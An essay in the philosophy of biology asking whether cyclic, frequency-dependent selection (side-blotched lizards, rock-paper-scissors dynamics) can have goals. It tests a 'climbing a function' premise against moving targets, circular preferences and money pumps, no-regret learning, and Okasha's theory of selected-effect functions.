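### A target that moves

Principia Cybernetica Web points out that a goal can be defined relative to something that moves, as when a heat-seeking missile chases a plane. Suppose the plane flies in a circle, and the missile matches the plane's velocity while closing the gap at a rate equal to the gap's length. The gap then shrinks by 63% in each unit of time, so the missile never quite reaches the plane. Its path gets ever closer to the plane's circle, although it is chasing the plane the whole time.

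The defender has a good reply, which is that the state should include the positions of both the plane and the missile. The distance between them is then a function that keeps falling.

The reply works less well when the target's movement depends on the pursuer. A donkey might turn a mill by walking in a circle, with a carrot hanging from a stick on its harness, always one metre ahead. The donkey wants the carrot, but the gap never shrinks. After each lap both are back where they were, so no function of the state has risen or fallen, leaving aside the donkey's growing tiredness. This is a counterexample even to the weakest version of premise 1, because an animal can have a goal that it makes no progress towards.

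The defender could amend Premise 1 to require only that a process would climb some function if its target stayed still, since the donkey would get closer if the carrot stopped moving. But selection among the lizards also meets this condition. Take zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, a loss worth −1 and the three types at frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their fitnesses are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the mean is zero. If these fitnesses stayed fixed, selection would raise the mean at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, initially 0.108, until the third type had taken over. The mean stays at zero because the fitnesses change as the population does. So if Premise 1 is amended to allow the donkey a goal, it no longer gives a reason to deny selection one.

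The defender might answer that selection, unlike the donkey, has no mind in which to hold a goal. That may well be true, but this answer replaces premise 1 with the requirement that a system represent its goal.

### Whether a moving field can guide selection

McShea applies field theory to natural selection by treating a lineage as goal-directed and its ecology as the field that guides it. His example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar that colonised the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, and the birds' descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and wiped them out. After it re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonised it again, and their descendants also lost flight. McShea counts this as plasticity because the lineage reached the same end twice.

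McShea concludes that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed, such as increases in body size, would be goal-directed if they occurred. Trends that result from chance or follow from mathematics alone would not be. For instance, a group of identical organisms can only become more varied, because variance can't be less than zero.

This view doesn't depend on premise 1. McShea's fields are physical things, such as a magnetic field or an island without predators, and the theory doesn't require a lineage to climb a function of its state. It does require the field to be stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides. McShea thinks this holds wherever selection occurs, and adds that only the parts of the ecology that matter for the trait have to be stable.

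Frequency-dependent selection is a problem for that claim. For a male lizard's throat colour, the most important part of the ecology is the throat colours of the other males, which change at the same rate as the population because those males are part of it. On Aldabra, by contrast, the absence of predators didn't depend on how many rails could still fly.

McShea could reply that the rules about which colour beats which guide the lizards. These rules may stay fixed for a long time, and they push the population in the same direction whenever the mix of colours is the same. But they mostly describe what the males do to one another, so it is doubtful that they form a structure larger than the population and outside it. The reply is more convincing for the orchids, because their pollinators are separate from them.

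The choice of entity also matters. The colours take about five years to go through a cycle, while the lizards mature in one year. The population may therefore be stable enough to act as a field for a single male, but it isn't stable enough to do so for its own mix of colours.

However, failing the stability requirement doesn't prove that a process has no goal, because McShea offers the theory as an empirical claim about how known goal-directed systems work and doesn't give necessary and sufficient conditions. The orchids support this caution, since the population returns to an even mix after a disturbance even though each colour's fitness shifts as quickly as the frequencies do.

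### Preferences that form a circle

People sometimes have preferences that no function can represent. A utility function represents someone's preferences if it gives a higher number to one option than to another exactly when the person prefers the first. When there are finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the person can compare any two options, counting indifference as a result. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. (With infinitely many options, a further condition is needed.)

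Suppose a tenant is choosing between three flats. A is the nicest and costs £1,000 a month, B is less nice and costs £900, and C is the worst and costs £800. The tenant thinks that a nicer flat is worth an extra £100 but not an extra £200, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these circular preferences, for the same reason that no score could match the majority of the three raters.

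The money-pump argument is meant to show that such preferences are irrational. The tenant has a lease on flat A, and an agent offers to exchange it for C for a £10 fee. The tenant prefers C and accepts. The agent then offers B for C, and then A for B, charging £10 each time. After three exchanges, each of which the tenant preferred to make, the tenant is back in flat A and £30 poorer.

Foresight can defeat this version of the argument. A tenant who knows that these three offers are coming can see that accepting the second will lead to accepting the third and ending up with A, while refusing it means keeping C, which the tenant prefers to A. So the tenant makes the first exchange, refuses the second and loses only £10. Philosophers have designed other money pumps that can exploit some people who plan ahead, but these pumps depend on further assumptions about how those people choose.

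Even if the tenant is irrational, an irrational goal can still be a goal, just as wanting to finish a marathon without training is an unwise goal. The tenant wants something at every exchange, and we can use that want to predict and explain the exchange, although no single function increases across all three.

But the defender can reply that the tenant seems to have had no purpose in making all three exchanges beyond the reasons for each one. The tenant had three goals in succession and no overall goal, and premise 1 is about whether a process as a whole has a goal. The watchman did have an overall goal, because he made the round to keep the doors checked. He prefers making rounds to standing still. That preference isn't circular, as it would be if he preferred each door to the one before it and the first door to the fourth.

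The watchman's preference ranks whole histories, such as an hour of checking doors and an hour of standing at one door. Premise 1 requires a ranking of momentary states, which is why the watchman is a counterexample and the tenant is a doubtful one. The defender could amend the premise to allow functions of histories, but total distance travelled is such a function, and it increases for every process that keeps moving. Without a further limit on the functions, all these processes would meet the condition, including selection that runs in circles.

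Selection among the lizards only partly resembles the tenant's exchanges. "Orange beats blue" compares two types of male, but a preference held by selection itself would have to compare states of the whole population. Selection also has no equivalent of the £30. The money pump works because the tenant consistently prefers more money to less. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, mean fitness is always zero, so a population that completes a cycle has lost nothing that the model measures. The charge of irrationality therefore doesn't apply to selection unless selection has some further interest that cycling damages.

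### Players who do well while their joint play circles

Even if a process as a whole has no goal, the individuals in it may have goals of their own. Game theorists measure how well such individuals do by their regret, which is the payoff the best fixed strategy would have earned against what the others actually did, minus the payoff the player earned. A player has no regret, in the technical sense, if this difference grows more slowly than time, so that the average regret shrinks to zero.

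Legacci and colleagues discuss a standard way to achieve this, exponential weights. Each choice gets a probability proportional to the exponential of the total payoff it would have earned so far. In continuous time the probabilities then follow the replicator equation, so the logarithm of a choice's probability grows at a rate equal to that choice's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Adding this up over time gives

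regret for not always playing choice i = ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0)

where xᵢ(0) is the probability of choice i at the start and xᵢ(T) is its probability at time T. Since no probability exceeds one, the first logarithm is never positive. A player who starts by showing heads with probability 0.2 can therefore never regret not having always shown heads by more than ln 5, or about 1.6, however long the game lasts. A player who starts with n equally likely choices has a regret of at most ln n, the bound that Legacci and colleagues give.

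If two players use this method in matching pennies and at least one starts with unequal probabilities, their joint play circles the equilibrium. Each time it returns to its starting point, the two logarithms are equal and the regret is zero, so over a full cycle neither player would have done better by always showing heads or always tails.

Having no regret is a weak standard. Legacci and colleagues cite a proof by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that in some games players can have negative regret forever while using only strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. But each of the two players succeeds by this standard even though their joint play makes no progress.

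A defender of premise 1 can welcome this result for the pair, which has no goal, but the premise also wrongly denies goals to the players. Each player's probabilities and expected payoff also return to their starting values after a lap, so neither player climbs any function of the state. If each of them is nevertheless trying to win pennies, then a participant can have a goal without climbing anything, just as the donkey can. The defender could reply that each player would climb if the other stood still, but that reply requires the amendment that also lets selection pass.

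### Traits in a population that never settles

Biologists face a similar question about the parts of organisms. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that the effect for which selection favoured a trait explains the trait's existence only when evolution follows a very simple course. Explaining traits this way is part of the appeal of the theory of functions that Okasha defends.

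Suppose zebras have stripes to deter biting flies. If the flies' preferences never change, striped zebras get fewer bites and replace plain ones, and the function explains the stripes. If flies instead evolve to prefer whichever pattern is common, stripes spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, and the flies' preferences change after a delay. About half the time, stripes then attract more bites than plain coats do. The theory of function still says that stripes have the function of reducing bites, although their frequency at a given moment may be due more to the bites they attracted than to the bites they prevented.

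In their second example, the population settles at a stable ratio of about one red-headed bird to every three black-headed ones. The species is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, whose red-headed birds fight for nesting holes while the black-headed birds put more effort into raising young. Red-headed birds have elevated testosterone, and according to the theory, the function of this trait is to defeat rivals for nesting holes. Christie and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have the trait rather than all of them or none. The explanation has to include the fact that red-headed birds do worse as they become more common, because they fight each other.

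Okasha replies that a function need only be part of the explanation, as it is even in simple cases. He uses the hawk-dove game to show that finches of both kinds can be well adapted. Two doves share a resource worth V, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks fight, the winner gets V and the loser loses C. If V is 1 and C is 4, a hawk gets −1.5 on average against another hawk and 1 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 0.5 against another dove. When a quarter of the population are hawks, both types average 0.375. No bird could then do better by switching, which makes each bird's behavior a best response to the rest of the population, and Okasha sees no difficulty in saying that their traits have functions.

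He agrees that the theory fails when selection never reaches a stable equilibrium. His example is the side-blotched lizard. He thinks its three male strategies have no functions, but the theory gives each one a function because it was advantageous for some particular reason at some point in the cycle. One could require that a trait also be useful now, but Okasha says functions would then keep "popping into and out of existence" as the population cycled.

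A strategy can spread without being the best response, so we need to correct Okasha's claim that most of the lizards at any time have a strategy that isn't adaptive and is therefore declining. In the zero-sum example above, the third type is the best response but makes up only 10% of the population. The first type, at 60%, also has above-average fitness, so 70% of the population belong to types that are spreading. Okasha's main point still holds, since 90% of the population are not making a best response, but only 30% have a declining strategy.

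The newer genetic evidence also complicates the example. If Corl and colleagues are right that males with a B allele turn blue when they win a territory and yellow when they don't, then the inherited trait is the ability to turn either colour. Okasha accepts that selection can give such a flexible response a function, and cites water fleas that grow protective teeth on their necks only when they sense predators. Turning yellow might then have a function, such as making the best of having no territory, even if the frequencies of the colours never settle.

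Okasha's condition for functions differs from premise 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, every organism ends up making a best response while mean fitness falls. In Mobilia's model with mutation, the population returns to its cycle after a disturbance, and some function rises as it returns, but the strategies never reach the stable equilibrium that Okasha requires. His argument is also about traits. An orange male that guards its females is pursuing a goal whether or not its strategy has a function, and Okasha has this kind of goal in mind when he treats organisms, rather than selection, as agents.

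A population can also keep returning to a state that is bad for its members. Okasha describes models in which selection drives a population to a point where each organism's fitness is at a minimum compared with the nearby alternatives. Mutants on either side do better and start to spread, but their spread changes the fitnesses in a way that pushes the population back, so the population shows persistence.

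We therefore can't infer that a process has a goal because its participants have goals, or that it lacks one because its participants are doing badly. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) argues more generally that a system can behave in new and robust ways even when a theory of its parts fully accounts for that behaviour. Knowing each lizard's goal doesn't settle whether the mix of colours returns to its course after a disturbance. To find out, biologists would have to disturb the mix, or wait for a bad season to disturb it, and observe whether it returns.
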